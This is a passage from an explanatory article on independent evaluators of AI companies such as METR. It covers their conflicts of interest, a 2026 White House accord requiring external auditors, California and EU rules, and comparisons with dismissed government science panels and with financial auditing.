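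One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. That risk gives METR a reason to be polite, though the evaluators evidently still objected.

### Auditors by 31 December

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, calls for AI companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) This is one of the accord's four commitments, which are voluntary, though Koch noted that President Trump called them "morally binding".

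Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may have to start without them.

METR could plausibly qualify, since the accord allows an evaluator as well as an auditor. OpenAI already presents its embedded assessments, including METR's, as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord. The other organisations founded by former laboratory staff are less likely to qualify, because none of them mainly audits companies.

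Even METR is currently too small to audit all six companies. Its study of one question at Anthropic took roughly half a year of one person's time, and continuous checks on several questions at six companies would take many times that. The companies might instead turn to accounting or consulting firms, which have more staff but less experience testing AI.

A company that chooses its own auditor can also avoid one it finds difficult. If other companies keep a veto over assessors' staff, as OpenAI does with Transluce, they could exclude their own former employees. Someone OpenAI had dismissed for mishandling information would have little chance of returning as an assessor.

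### What the law requires

No US federal law requires AI companies to accept outside evaluation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to disclose how much they involved outside evaluators in assessing catastrophic risks, but a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

The European Union goes further with its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to use independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when they cannot find a qualified one. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. This gives companies some legal reason to let evaluators in, but it does not make the evaluators' findings binding. If an evaluator finds that a model is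 dangerous, the company can still reach its own judgement, whereas ACIP recommendations that the CDC has adopted bind most private insurers.

### Comparing the AI organisations with the government cases

| | Bodies founded by government advisers | AI organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the advice is for | Ministers and agencies, sometimes doctors, states or the public | AI companies, governments and the public |
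| Official body to rival | Usually, or one that has just closed | None inside the companies; some governments have institutes that test AI |
| Evidence | Mostly public | Often held by the companies |
| What former insiders may say | Most things, apart from confidential data | Depends partly on their contracts |
| Financial stake in the former institution | None | Possibly shares |

The dismissed particle panel sent its advice to the EPA, which had a legal duty to protect public health, whereas METR advises Anthropic, a company that also answers to its investors. METR can address governments instead, but those governments may have no power to act on its findings.

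Readers could compare the particle panel's advice with that of CASAC, the official committee. They had no official advice to compare with METR's, because no public committee had studied Anthropic's rate of progress before METR did.

The particle panel could review the EPA's draft because the agency had published it. The AI organisations' position is closer to that of the Vaccine Integrity Project, which lacked ACIP's unpublished data on vaccine safety. Outsiders do reveal some AI incidents. According to Koch, OpenAI disclosed the July attack only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. But a failure that harms nobody outside a company may leave no public trace.

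David Nutt could repeat his whole case against the government's drug policy the day after his dismissal, but people who leave AI companies usually still owe them confidentiality. OpenAI once also made departing staff promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had earned, as Vox reported in May 2024. It dropped the practice within days, but the ordinary duty to keep secrets remained. California's law protects safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to managers with power to act, but not those who report them to a nonprofit.

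Former employees of an AI company, unlike former EPA staff, may own shares in the organisation they criticise. They may hold enough to lose heavily if their criticism succeeds, or may have given up their shares to speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo told The New York Times in 2024 that he was prepared to lose about $1.7 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign its agreement. Members of official US science committees had to declare their financial interests, but no similar rule covers the founders of these nonprofits. The founders should say publicly whether they still own shares in any company they judge.

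### Where the comparison helps and where it misleads

The government examples are most useful as a guide to how AI organisations should behave. Independent SAGE damaged its case by suppressing a dissent, whereas METR told readers that its team was not unanimous about Anthropic. The comparison also suits organisations that work from public material, such as the AI Futures Project, which can publish a policy proposal without a company's permission, just as Independent SAGE could publish its contact-tracing plan without the government's.

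The comparison with the particle panel misleads when the work depends on access. The panel's members had already lost their posts, so they could attack the EPA's reasoning without risking anything else. An AI evaluator that attacks a company may lose the data it needs for its next assessment, so the organisations freest to criticise may know the least. Elections also helped the panel, because a new administration reopened the decision on fine particles. A company's managers, by contrast, can stay as long as its board supports them.

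Financial auditing is a better comparison for evaluators inside AI companies. Auditors also depend on access to a company's records, and the company usually pays them, which creates a conflict of interest. But a listed company must be audited, and a US regulator can inspect the audits and punish auditors for bad work. METR and the other assessors at OpenAI have neither guaranteed access nor this kind of supervision.
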